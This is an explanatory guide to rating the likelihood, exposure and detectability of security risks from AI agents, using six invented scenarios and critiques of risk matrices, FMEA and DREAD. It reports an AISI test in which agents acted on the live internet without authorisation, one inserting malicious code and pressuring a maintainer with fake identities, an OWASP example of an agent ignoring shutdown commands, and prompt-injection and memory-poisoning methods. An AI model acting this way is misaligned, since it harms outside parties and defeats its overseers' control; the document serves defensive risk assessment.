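The strongest recent evidence about scenario 6 is the *Incident Report* (August 2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report describes an evaluation in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer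 to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Ten out of 122 is about 8%. AISI doesn't give a margin of error, but a standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%.

Even this wide interval is too narrow, because it assumes that the runs were independent and alike. Some runs affected others, since one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The results also differed greatly between models. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions it catalogued to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. These actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models. The overall rate of 8% therefore depends mostly on the share of runs that used Mythos 5.

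The 8% figure is a rate per run under unusual conditions, not a yearly likelihood for a deployed agent. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. The task was to break into a network, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made this appear impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits. Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI says it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is" in other contexts.

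If the invented company's coding agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year, it would take unauthorised action about 800 times at AISI's rate, which is hard to believe of an agent that fixes bugs in its owner's software. But even if it enters an outside system in only one task in 50,000, there is an 18% chance that this happens at least once in the year, because it carries out so many tasks.

AISI's result is best used to rule out the lowest rating, 1, for scenario 6, since a team can no longer argue that agents don't do such things. AISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently reported incidents of their own. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A likelihood rating should therefore name the model it applies to, and a change of model is a reason to rate again.

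### Attackers who adapt

Some security specialists would object to rating likelihood at all. Past floods are a fair guide to future ones, but attackers adapt to the defences they find. If the invented company blocks malicious emails, the same people may try to edit the knowledge base instead, so the fix for scenario 1 would raise the likelihood of scenario 3. On this view, incident counts describe attacks on earlier defences, and any likelihood rating for an adaptive attack is a guess.

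The evidence on prompt injection partly supports the objection. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security, because a model may resist all of them and still fall to a new one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) goes further, saying in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing it is impossible in the general case.

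But Schneier also says that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases, and a workshop rates specific cases. It helps to separate the chance that someone tries from the chance that they succeed. Testers can measure the chance of success against attackers who adapt. In Anthropic's coding tests, an attacking tool that learns from experience made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Claude Opus 5. Both models used extended thinking and had no added safeguards. The tool had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models, an advantage that real attackers rarely have. They usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase their risk of being caught. But a real attacker may invent an attack the tool never tried.

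The number of attempts is harder to estimate, but the team can get some idea from what an attacker would gain. An attacker can do much more with a company's signing keys than with one customer's address, and can make more money from false payment details than from a $50 refund. Mail logs and the experience of similar companies also help.

A team that leaves likelihood out of its priorities is implicitly making a poor estimate, because it treats an everyday fraud and a planted backdoor as equally probable. Even Microsoft's impact-first approach requires a likelihood estimate to choose the response.

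The objection is a good reason to avoid false precision. The hypothetical team shouldn't report a 64% chance of a leaked record when its attack rate and count of attempts are uncertain, but it can still defend "more likely than not". If the plausible range covers several likelihood levels, the team records that range beside its chosen level, along with the evidence that would narrow it.

### Likelihood ratings for the six scenarios

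The invented team rates the same outcomes as it did for impact.

1. **Leaked customer record: 4.** The team's own test and its mail logs suggest a chance of about 64%. The true figure could be much lower if the successes depend on one weakness that few attackers find, or higher if the search missed many attempts. The team chooses 4 and notes a range of 3 to 5.
2. **Undue refunds: 5.** The outcome is a month with about 200 undue refunds, and the accounts show three such months in the past year. At that average, the chance of at least one more in the next year is about 95%. The attack needs no technical skill, and a user whom the agent refuses can simply ask again.
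3. **Poisoned knowledge base: 2.** Only staff can edit the help articles, so an outsider needs a stolen account or an accomplice. The team puts the chance that someone gets in and plants false payment details at 15%. It thinks there is then a 30% chance that the details stay up long enough to deceive 300 customers. Multiplying the two gives 4.5%.
4. **Stolen signing keys: 3.** The coding agent installs packages every day, and the team thinks there is a 30% chance that one of them is malicious. Many malicious packages look for other things or fail to find the keys, so the team halves the figure to 15%. Both numbers are rough, but the result would stay at level 3 even if it were three times as high.
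5. **Backdoored model: 1.** Somebody would have to plant a backdoor in the particular model that the company chose, and it would have to survive the company's own adjustments and produce flaws that reviewers miss. The team puts this below 1%. This is its least certain rating, because the absence of known cases is weak evidence about an attack designed to stay hidden.
6. **Unauthorised entry into an outside system: 3.** AISI's report shows that agents can attempt this kind of thing without being told to. The company's agent has easier tasks, but it also has internet access and sometimes comes across credentials. Over 10,000 tasks, level 3 corresponds to between one entry in 95,000 tasks and one in 14,000. The team is therefore betting that its agent is over a thousand times less likely to misbehave in a given task than the agents in AISI's test. If its logs show even a few failed attempts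 to enter outside systems, it should raise the rating to 4.

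## Exposure and detectability

Many rating schemes add columns to impact and likelihood, commonly exposure and detectability. Exposure is how accessible the system is to an attacker and how much the attacker can reach once inside. Detectability is how likely defenders are to notice the scenario in time to limit the harm. Both deserve discussion in a workshop, but impact and likelihood already include much of what exposure and detectability measure, so multiplying in another column can distort a team's priorities.

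### Two meanings of exposure

"Exposed" can mean that many people can reach a system, or that compromising it could do a lot of damage. In the invented company, anyone with an email address can write to the support agent, which can do only moderate damage. Far fewer people can influence the coding agent, but it works on a computer that holds the company's signing keys. Two participants could therefore correctly name different agents as the more exposed one.

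The two meanings of exposure belong in different ratings. Reach, or who can get input to the model, affects likelihood because a system that more people can reach will face more attempted attacks. Extent, or which data, tools and permissions are exposed, affects impact because it limits how much damage a successful attack can do.

A team can tell likelihood from impact by asking what a fix would change. If the company let only logged-in customers write to the support agent, the likelihood of scenario 1 would fall because fewer outsiders could attempt it, but a leaked record would do as much harm as before. Moving the signing keys to another computer would lower the impact of malicious packages, which would arrive just as often but could steal less.

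### Rating an agent's exposure

The team starts by listing each agent's untrusted input, private data and outward channels.

| | Support agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Email from anyone | Packages, web pages and a base model, all made by outsiders |
| Private data | Every customer's record | Source code and signing keys |
| Outward channels | Email replies to any address | The internet, and the code that the company ships |

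To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs a way to get text into the system, data worth taking, and a way to get the data out. Removing any one of these stops the theft. For example, if the support agent could send a record only to the address stored in that record, the outsider in scenario 1 would receive nothing.

But the lists don't cover every kind of harm. In Scenario 2, the attacker wants the agent to use its refund tool, and no private data is involved. The team therefore also writes down what each agent can do, such as pay refunds or change code.

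Microsoft advises teams to map where untrusted data enters a system, and to treat every boundary where that data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. This is good advice for mapping, but it doesn't help much with ranking, because nearly everything the support agent reads crosses such a boundary. So the hypothetical team grades reach on a finer scale.

| Exposure (reach only) | Who or what can influence the agent |
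|---|---|
| 5 | Anyone can send input straight to it |
| 4 | Anyone with a customer account can send input to it |
| 3 | Outsiders cannot address it, but it may come across their material or systems while working |
| 2 | Only staff, or someone with a stolen staff account |
| 1 | Only someone who has tampered with one particular supplier's product |

Scenarios 1 and 2 get a 5, because anyone can email the support agent. Scenario 3 gets a 2, because only staff can edit the help articles. Scenario 4 gets a 3, because a stranger can publish a malicious package but can't make the coding agent install it. Scenario 5 gets a 1, because the attacker would have to tamper with the one model the company chose. Scenario 6 has no attacker, but the team gives it a 3 because the agent comes across outside systems and stray credentials as it works.

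The team accounts for extent in the impact rating rather than on a separate scale. It goes through the lists of data and tools for each scenario, asks whether the attack could reach each item, and corrects the impact rating if it has missed something.

### Ten characteristics to check

OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, lists ten characteristics that can make a software flaw more dangerous. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and the total raises the flaw's CVSS score. The list is also useful as an exposure checklist without the scoring. The table gives the condition for a full point on each characteristic, and the last column shows what the characteristic affects.

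| Characteristic | Full point if the agent... | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | acts in live or critical systems without human approval | Extent |
| Tools | has broad, powerful tools, such as control of databases or cloud services | Extent |
| Language | plans and uses tools directly from instructions in ordinary language | Reach |
| Context | makes decisions from many signals in its surroundings | Reach |
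| Non-determinism | varies widely in what it does, with weak limits | Visibility |
| Opacity | leaves no way to trace why it acted | Visibility |
| Persistence | keeps long-term memory between sessions | Extent |
| Identity | can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts | Extent |
| Multi-agent | works with other agents in complex arrangements | Reach and extent |
| Self-modification | can change its own tools or control flow, or write and run code | Extent |

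Visibility is part of detectability because it describes how well defenders can see what the agent is doing. Non-determinism is the hardest to place because it affects likelihood but also makes odd behaviour harder to spot in an agent with no settled routine. OWASP also names non-determinism, along with opacity and identity, as a main contributor to the risk that nobody can trace an agent's actions.

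Opacity can mean that logs don't record what the agent did or that nobody can explain why it did it, and a workshop should separate the two. Staff who read outgoing mail can notice a leaked record without understanding why the model sent it. Explanations matter more afterwards, when the company has to prevent another leak.

Sorting the list also shows that agents with the same total can need different remedies. An agent with full points only for language and context scores 2, as does one with full points only for tools and identity. The first takes in a lot from its surroundings but may be able to do little harm, so the remedy is to restrict what it reads. The second could do a lot of harm, though perhaps no outsider can influence it, and the remedy is to restrict what it can do.

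### Counting the same fact twice

Suppose someone in the invented workshop suggests multiplying likelihood, impact and exposure. Multiplying ordinal ratings is already questionable, and this formula has another problem.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Exposure | Likelihood × impact | Likelihood × impact × exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaked customer record | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 60 |
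| 2. Undue refunds | 5 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 3. Poisoned knowledge base | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4. Stolen signing keys | 3 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 5. Backdoored model | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Entry into an outside system | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 36 |

Adding exposure to the two factors moves the undue refunds from fourth place to second and the stolen signing keys from first to third. The company would then rank the $10,000 loss above a theft that lets a stranger send its customers malicious software.

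Nobody has learned anything new about refunds in the meantime. The team rated their likelihood 5 partly because anyone can try, and then rated their exposure 5 for the same reason. The two ratings are identical in five of the six scenarios, so the formula in effect multiplies impact by the square of likelihood, which favours frequent, minor harm over rare, serious harm.

An exposure column that measured extent would instead count impact twice and push the ranking the other way. A column that mixed the two meanings would be worse, because nobody could tell which rating it was inflating. The invented team uses exposure as evidence for its other ratings and leaves it out of the calculation.

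### A published formula with three factors

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, published a formula of this kind in August 2025. They built an AI agent that monitors a computer network, listed ten threats to it, and scored each as

$$R = P \times I \times E$$

P is the probability that the threat occurs, I is its impact, and E is its exploitability, which covers "system exposure, access requirements, and attack complexity". Each gets a value from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

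Exposure, access and complexity all help determine whether a threat occurs, so P should already reflect them. One of the paper's examples is a threat that is highly likely, has a high impact and is hard to exploit. A difficult attack may still be probable if the reward is large enough to attract many skilled attackers. But the difficulty has already lowered P as much as it should, and a low E lowers the score again.

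The example scores 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, which Zambare and colleagues describe as high priority. In their results, two threats have these ratings: manipulation of the agent's goals and poisoning of its knowledge base. They share the lowest score of the ten threats. Without the third factor, the score would depend only on probability and impact, and both would tie for first place with three other threats.

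The formula would make more sense if P were the chance that somebody attempts the attack and E the chance that an attempt succeeds. But both values would have to be actual probabilities, and together they would make up the likelihood rating rather than being separate from it.

### Where the detection rating comes from

Detectability ratings come from engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or production process can fail and decides which to fix. According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), the method began in the US military in 1949 and reached the car industry through Ford in the 1970s.

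The traditional version rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection. A detection rating of 1 means the checks will almost certainly catch the failure, and 10 means they can't. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

Quality Digest (2020) illustrates the weakness with two equally frequent failures, both rated 8 for occurrence. The first is rated 10 for severity and 3 for detection, because inspectors catch nearly all the faulty parts but any that escape can kill a customer. The second is rated 3 for severity and 10 for detection, because inspectors catch almost none of the faulty parts but these cause only minor annoyance. Both failures have a risk priority number of 240.

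AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), the manual of an American car industry group, already advised companies against using the risk priority number as their main measure of risk or setting a threshold above which they must act. In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the number with a table of action priorities.

*AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (Gray, 2019), a presentation by an AIAG director, explains why a new table replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings. The product weights all three factors equally and can't distinguish between combinations that give the same number. For example, 21 combinations give 80, with severities ranging from 1 to 10. The new table assigns high, medium or low priority to each of the 1,000 possible combinations, giving most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and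 least to detection.

The draft table in VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018) gives high priority to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 6 or more, however good the detection. Detection can change the priority at lower severity and occurrence ratings. With a severity of 5 to 8 and an occurrence of 4 or 5, a detection rating of 5 or 6 gives high priority, and a rating of 4 or less gives medium. When a failure has high priority, the team must improve its controls or write down why the present ones are adequate. According to the draft, the table ranks the need for action, not the size of the risk.

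The change doesn't necessarily create more work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and compared the table with a rule that requires action when the risk priority number reaches 100. Acting on high and medium priorities took the same amount of work as following the rule, and acting only on high priorities took less. Real products may have a different mix of ratings, but the result suggests that the change mainly affects which failures get attention.

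### Detectability is not discoverability

Some schemes for rating software threats, of which the older scheme DREAD is the best known, have a factor called discoverability, which is how easily an attacker can find the flaw. This is another aspect of likelihood and is different from detectability, which is about what the defenders notice.

Confusing discovery with detection reverses the scale, because easy discovery by attackers is bad for the company and easy detection of attacks is good. Suppose half the invented team takes a 5 to mean "attackers will easily find this" and the other half takes it to mean "we would probably never notice". The first half rates the undue refunds 5, because any user can think of asking for money, and the second half rates them 1, because the refunds show up in the company's records. The first half rates the backdoored model 1, and the second half rates it 5.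 Both scenarios then average 3, although the whole team agrees that they are opposites.

Raters can also reverse the scale by mistake, because a high detectability rating sounds as though it should mean easy to detect. Barsalou describes a detection rating of 2 as excellent and 10 as very poor, but in a later passage of the same peer-reviewed article on the method, high values indicate a high chance of detection. Workshop participants could make the same mistake. To prevent this, the invented team heads its column "1 = noticed at once, 5 = probably never noticed" and prints the heading on every page.

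### Noticing in time

Detection is useful only if it comes before the harm is complete. In FMEA for a new design, the detection rating covers only tests done before the design goes into production. For faults that arise on the road, VDA QMC describes a separate scale for monitoring. This scale rates whether the car or its driver will detect the fault and respond within the "fault tolerant time interval", which is roughly how long the fault can last before it becomes dangerous. A fault that the car reports only after this interval gets the same worst rating as one it never reports.

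Scenarios involving an AI agent have such intervals too. In scenario 1, only seconds pass between the agent opening the record and sending it. In scenario 4, the package can copy the signing keys just as quickly, but customers are harmed only when the thief uses them. If the company notices the theft the same day, it may be able to revoke the keys before they are used.

Somebody must also be able to act on the warning. OWASP describes a hypothetical trading agent that misreads an instruction and starts making unauthorised, high-risk trades. Staff notice, but the agent ignores their shutdown commands, and the company has no separate way to stop it. The company loses money until staff disconnect the network by hand.

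A control that stops an action before it does harm is hard to rate because it could count as either detection or prevention. Quality Digest discusses a factory where workers sometimes placed a metal part wrongly under a drill. Electrical contacts kept the drill from starting unless the part was in position, and the drilling errors disappeared. In the article's analysis, the detection rating improves from 8 to 2, but the new table still gives the problem high priority because workers misplace parts as often as before. The article defends this result on the grounds that workers still have to keep repositioning parts. For an AI agent, it seems simpler to count a control that blocks the harmful action as lowering likelihood, and to use detectability only for harm that people can still limit after the action has begun.

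### Why AI failures are often quiet

Microsoft lists two failures of AI systems that are less obvious than a server crash: the silent removal of data, and confident wrong answers that people accept as fact. In scenario 3, the false payment details arrive in a polite, well-written email from the company's real support address. The system keeps running, and the customer has no reason to complain until the company asks for the money again.

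Missing records make attacks even harder to detect. An ordinary server log may show that the support agent opened a customer's record at 10:14, which it does hundreds of times a day. To recognise an attack, a reviewer also needs to see the email that the agent had just read. Microsoft recommends logging prompts and the other text that the model receives, and signalling when untrusted data has influenced an output. OWASP also recommends logging each tool call, with the agent, tool, time, parameters and purpose.

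A team that has these logs can still miss a slow attack, because no single entry looks alarming. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker spends weeks giving a marketing agent with long-term memory harmless-looking preferences, such as which kinds of website to use as sources. The attacker then asks for a promotional article, a request that looks normal on its own, and the agent publishes one with links to malicious sites.

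An attack can also weaken monitoring. When Zambare and colleagues flooded their network-monitoring agent with recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets a second, its dashboard updates slowed. They also warn that someone who alters the agent's alert history could make it miss a repeated attack. A team should therefore be wary of a good detectability rating that depends on the agent reporting its own problems.

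### A separate factor, or a guide to the response

The argument for including detectability in the priority is that teams tend to neglect attacks they can't detect. Incident counts miss these attacks, which can also last longer and recur. If two scenarios are equally likely and do equal harm each time, the one that is harder to detect will probably do more damage over a year. The 2019 handbook gave detection less weight but didn't remove it.

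However, a carefully worded impact rating already includes the effect of slow detection. The invented team rated the poisoned knowledge base 4 because it expected 300 customers to pay the thief "before anyone noticed". If the company noticed after three customers had paid, the impact would be lower. Multiplying that 4 by a poor detectability rating would count the same delay twice, much as the exposure column counted reach twice. Multiplication also lets good detection offset severe harm, which is the fault the car industry set out to correct.

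The second argument is stronger for a team that rates impact in this way. It may be weaker for a team that rates only the immediate damage of a single event. That team could follow the car industry's compromise and give detection the least weight. In Microsoft's impact-first approach, detectability would fit beside likelihood as a guide to the response. The invented team records detectability beside each scenario and uses it to decide what kind of control to buy.

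If a scenario could go unnoticed, the plan has to include a way to detect it. In scenario 3, for example, a simple program could compare any account number in an outgoing email with the company's real one. If the company would notice the scenario at once, more monitoring would waste money, and the plan should specify who may stop the agent.

### Detectability ratings for the six scenarios

The hypothetical team borrows another rule from the car industry. Quality Digest reports that under the new handbook, human inspection in a production process can't be rated better than 6 out of 10 for detection. The two best levels on the team's scale require an automatic alert.

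| Level | When the company would notice |
|---|---|
| 1 | An automatic alert shows it at once, in time to prevent most of the harm |
| 2 | An automatic alert usually shows it within hours, in time to prevent much of the harm |
| 3 | Staff will probably notice within days, in time to limit some of the harm |
| 4 | Somebody may notice, but usually after most of the harm |
| 5 | Probably nobody notices, or not until the harm is complete |

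1. **Leaked customer record: 3.** Staff read a sample of the support agent's replies every day. They would probably notice the leak within days, and could then warn the customer and block the sender.
2. **Undue refunds: 1.** The payment system flags a surge in refunds on the first day. In the three bad months, staff saw the flag but waited for the monthly check of the accounts before doing anything. The company lacks a person with the authority to pause refunds, which better monitoring would not provide.
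3. **Poisoned knowledge base: 5.** The false details look like any other answer. The company would probably find out from overdue bills, after the customers had paid the thief.
4. **Stolen signing keys: 4.** The network logs record the package's connection to the thief, but no alert draws attention to it. The company would most likely hear about the package from outside researchers. It might then cancel the keys before the thief used them, which is why the team stops short of 5.
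5. **Backdoored model: 5.** Even if reviewers found several of the security flaws, they would probably correct them one by one without suspecting the model.
6. **Unauthorised entry into an outside system: 2.** An automatic alert reports any login by the coding agent to a system that isn't on its approved list. Staff can usually stop the agent within hours, but by then it is already inside.

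## Products, sums and matrices

A combination rule is the formula, matrix or table that turns separate ratings into a priority. The most common rule multiplies likelihood by impact. Some teams also multiply by detectability, as the car industry once did with its risk priority number. The invented team's ratings give different rankings depending on whether detectability is included.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Detectability | L × I | Rank | L × I × D | Rank |
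|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaked customer record | 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 2= | 36 | 3 |
| 2. Undue refunds | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 3. Poisoned knowledge base | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 2 |
| 4. Stolen signing keys | 3 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| 5. Backdoored model | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 25 | 4 |
| 6. Entry into an outside system | 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 2= | 24 | 5 |

Adding detectability to the score changes the rank of every scenario except the stolen signing keys. The poisoned knowledge base rises from fifth to second, and the undue refunds fall from fourth to last. Without detectability, the leaked record and the entry into an outside system both score 12, although one is more likely and the other does more harm. With detectability, their scores differ by 12 points.

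Multiplying by detectability counts slow detection twice, because the impact ratings already account for it. Leaving detectability out removes the double counting, but it doesn't make multiplying the remaining ratings valid.

### Relabelling the scale

Because the ratings are ordinal, the team could have numbered the impact levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead. Every judgement would still hold, with the stolen keys worse than the leaked record and the leaked record worse than the refunds, but the products would change.

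| Scenario | Impact labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Impact labelled 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Stolen signing keys | 15 | 48 |
| 6. Entry into an outside system | 12 | 24 |
| 1. Leaked customer record | 12 | 16 |
| 2. Undue refunds | 10 | 10 |
| 3. Poisoned knowledge base | 8 | 16 |
| 5. Backdoored model | 5 | 16 |

The refunds drop from fourth to last, and the backdoored model rises from last to a three-way tie for third. Nobody has changed their mind about any scenario, so the ranking must depend partly on the labels. If anything, the new labels suit this company better, because its cost limits rise from $1,000 to $20,000, $250,000 and $5 million, each at least 12 times the one before.

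Multiplication works for real quantities. A 15% chance of losing $1 million is equivalent, on average, to losing $150,000, and no choice of labels can alter that. Adding ordinal ratings can also give the right order in one special case, when each level on both scales is the same multiple of the level below. The ratings then behave like logarithms, and

$$\log(\text{probability} \times \text{cost}) = \log(\text{probability}) + \log(\text{cost})$$

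The invented scales don't meet this condition, because the upper limits of the likelihood levels rise tenfold, then fivefold, then less than twofold. If the team added its ratings anyway, it would get a third ranking from the same ratings, with the stolen keys on 8 and the refunds, the leaked record and the outside system tied on 7.

For the same reason, half the score doesn't mean half the risk. When Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz added defences to their test chatbot, its risk score fell from 20 to 10, but the share of successful attacks fell by more than four-fifths.

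### Twenty-five cells and 14 scores

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Each cell has a priority, which usually comes from multiplying the two ratings. A five-by-five grid has 25 cells but only 14 distinct products. Three cells score 4, for example, and none score 7, 11 or 19.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz divide the products into four bands. Applied to the invented ratings, their bands give these results.

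| Band | Score | Cells in the grid | Invented scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 20 or more | 3 | None |
| High | 12 to 19 | 5 | 1, 4 and 6 |
| Medium | 6 to 11 | 7 | 2 and 3 |
| Low | 5 or less | 10 | 5 |

The backdoored model scores 1 × 5 and is rated Low, despite having the highest possible impact. Any scenario with the lowest likelihood must be rated Low, because its score cannot exceed 1 × 5. A negligible nuisance that happens every week scores 5 × 1 and gets the same priority.

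A 0.9% chance each year comes to nearly 9% over ten years. There is a case for accepting some very rare catastrophes, since a company can't guard against all of them, but it might reasonably want its directors to decide whether to accept this one. They are unlikely to hear of a scenario rated Low. The likelihood of the backdoored model is also the rating the team is least sure of, and raising it by one level would make the scenario Medium.

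The boundaries between bands also affect ratings. *STRIDE-AI* defines Critical as a score of 20 or more in its text, but as a score above 20 in the caption to its matrix. On a five-by-five grid, only the 5 × 5 cell would be Critical under the caption's definition. The attack on the test chatbot scored 20, so it is Critical according to the text but only High according to the caption.

### Criticisms of risk matrices

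The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Tony Cox. Cox writes that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10% (quoted in Eight to Late, *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, 2009).

One reason is that each cell covers a wide range. On the invented scales, an 11% chance of losing $21,000 and a 50% chance of losing $250,000 both rate 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, so both score 9. Their expected losses are about $2,300 and $125,000.

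A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A 10% chance of losing $5 million scores 2 × 4 = 8, which ranks it below the smaller risk that scored 9, although its average loss of $500,000 is more than 200 times as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and illustrates it with an example from Cox about two fuel-leak hazards.

Even the top and bottom bands can overlap in expected loss. Under the *STRIDE-AI* bands, a 91% chance of losing $260,000 scores 5 × 4 = 20 and is rated Critical, with an expected loss of about $237,000. A 0.9% chance of losing $50 million scores 1 × 5 = 5 and is rated Low, although its expected loss is $450,000, because the highest impact level has no upper limit.

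Cox's most serious criticism concerns lists on which the likely scenarios do little harm and the unlikely ones do a lot. Eight to Late (2009) explains that a matrix can be "worse than useless" on such lists, because a random ranking would do better. For example, a two-by-two grid might split likelihood at 50% and loss at $50,000. It would rate scenarios that are high on one axis and low on the other as medium, and those that are low on both as low.

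| Chance | Loss | Average cost | Priority on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $10,000 | $6,500 | Medium |
| 40% | $35,000 | $14,000 | Low |
| 10% | $65,000 | $6,500 | Medium |

The grid gives the lowest priority to the scenario with the highest average cost. In each row, the probability in percent and the loss in thousands of dollars add up to 75. Whenever the grid ranks one scenario that fits this pattern above another, the order is wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

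In workshop lists, the more likely scenarios are probably less harmful, though real lists rarely follow this pattern exactly. People tend to leave out scenarios that are both unlikely and harmless, and a company has usually already dealt with any that are both likely and disastrous. On the invented team's list, the most likely scenario does the least harm and the least likely one is among the most harmful.

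People also avoid the ends of a scale. Eight to Late reports an analysis by Hubbard, another critic of scoring methods, in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If a scenario's two ratings are both 3 or 4, their product is 9, 12 or 16. Under the *STRIDE-AI* bands, 9 is Medium, while 12 and 16 are High. If both ratings are 3, raising either one to 4 therefore moves the scenario from Medium to High.

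### The matrix as a tool for discussion

Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, accepts many of these limits but argues that the matrix keeps risk workshops on track and promotes discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He adds that it produces results quickly and presents complicated information in a form managers can understand.

Talbot also objects to reading Cox's article as a condemnation of matrices. Cox concluded that people should use them "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". Talbot considers the article's table of consequences a poor example of how to define consequences, which suggests that better definitions would avoid some of the problems.

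The defence is a convincing argument for rating likelihood and impact separately and for using the grid during the workshop. If one person rates the leaked record 4 × 3 and another rates it 2 × 3, they can see that they disagree and find out whether the disagreement is about the number of malicious emails or the strength of the filter. But the defence doesn't justify multiplying the ratings afterwards and sorting the list by the result. Better definitions wouldn't fix the multiplication either, since the invented scales have a number at every level and still produced all the errors above.

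### DREAD and why Microsoft dropped it

DREAD is a sum of ratings that Microsoft adopted early in its work on software security. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DREAD Threat Modeling* gives its five parts, each rated from 0 to 10:

- *Damage potential*: how much harm the attack does.
- *Reproducibility*: how reliably the attack works when someone repeats it.
- *Exploitability*: how easy the attack is to carry out.
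- *Affected users*: how many people it harms.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker can find the flaw.

The total runs from 0 to 50, although people often divide it by five to get back to a scale of 0 to 10.

Adam Shostack, who was in charge of Microsoft's threat-modelling process in 2008, recalls in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that people added steps to the process without understanding their drawbacks. They added DREAD because a threat-modelling method "obviously" needed some way to manage risk. In his view, DREAD added numbers without defining their scales, which risked making a judgement look like a calculation.

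*The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, gives his fullest explanation. Raters had no way to tell a 6 for damage from a 7, so their scores were inconsistent, especially in the middle of the scale. Teams also set an arbitrary cutoff, such as fixing everything above 6.5, which made the difference between a 6 and a 7 decisive. They also tended to underestimate how easily outsiders would discover flaws in their own product.

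Discoverability was also a problem because it can go from 1 to 10 overnight when somebody publishes the flaw. The score is the average of five equally weighted parts, so this change raises it by 1.8 points. A flaw that scored 5.5 on Monday, below the threshold, would score 7.3 on Tuesday. Microsoft needed a different method for flaws that outsiders had reported, and its two ranking systems repeatedly gave conflicting results. According to Shostack, this led the company to switch to a bug bar, a list that sets out in advance how serious each type of flaw is.

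DREAD's creators claimed less for it than its users did. The system was documented in *Writing Secure Code*, and one of the book's two writers later conceded on a Microsoft blog that they had developed it without "any real academic rigor". In Microsoft's *dread and the phb* (2007), he explains that DREAD is meant to help a technical discussion, and that managers should hear the results of that discussion instead of a score. He would not assign a score at all. This is close to Talbot's defence of the matrix, and Microsoft's experience shows how easily people keep using the number after the discussion is over.

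Some teams say DREAD works well for them. In 2019, a member of a security mailing list wrote that his company's testers used it and that their scoring was clear and consistent. Shostack (2019), in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, replied that they must have added something to it, perhaps a set of examples showing what counts as a 7 or a 3. That seems right, so such examples could have fixed the inconsistency, but they would not have stopped discoverability scores from changing, because a flaw really does become easier to find once it is public.

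### Weighted sums in two systems from 2026

A weighted sum multiplies each rating by a number that represents its importance and adds the results. Two systems published in 2026 use this method to rank threats to AI, and both have a language model supply ratings.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCPThreatHive*, describe a platform that collects reports of threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. They adapted its scoring from DREAD. The default formula is

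$$R = 0.35L + 0.30S + 0.20I + 0.15D$$

L is the severity of the impact, rated on a seven-level scale and divided by 7. S is the share of attacks that succeed. I is how long the effect lasts, from 0.5 for a passing effect to 1.0 for a long-term one. D is how easy the attack is, from 0.33 if only an insider could do it to 1.0 if it is trivial.

The platform then applies multipliers of 1.20 for attacks that work by influencing the model's reasoning, 1.15 for those that chain tools together, and 1.10 for those that are hard to observe. It multiplies the result by 10 and caps it at 10.0. In the worked example, direct prompt injection has a base score of 0.855. The 1.20 multiplier and the scaling by 10 bring this to 10.26, which the platform caps at 10.0 and classes as Critical. Shen and colleagues take this to agree with the evidence that direct prompt injection is the best-established threat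 of its kind, but they chose the weights themselves, so one expected result is not enough to validate the formula.

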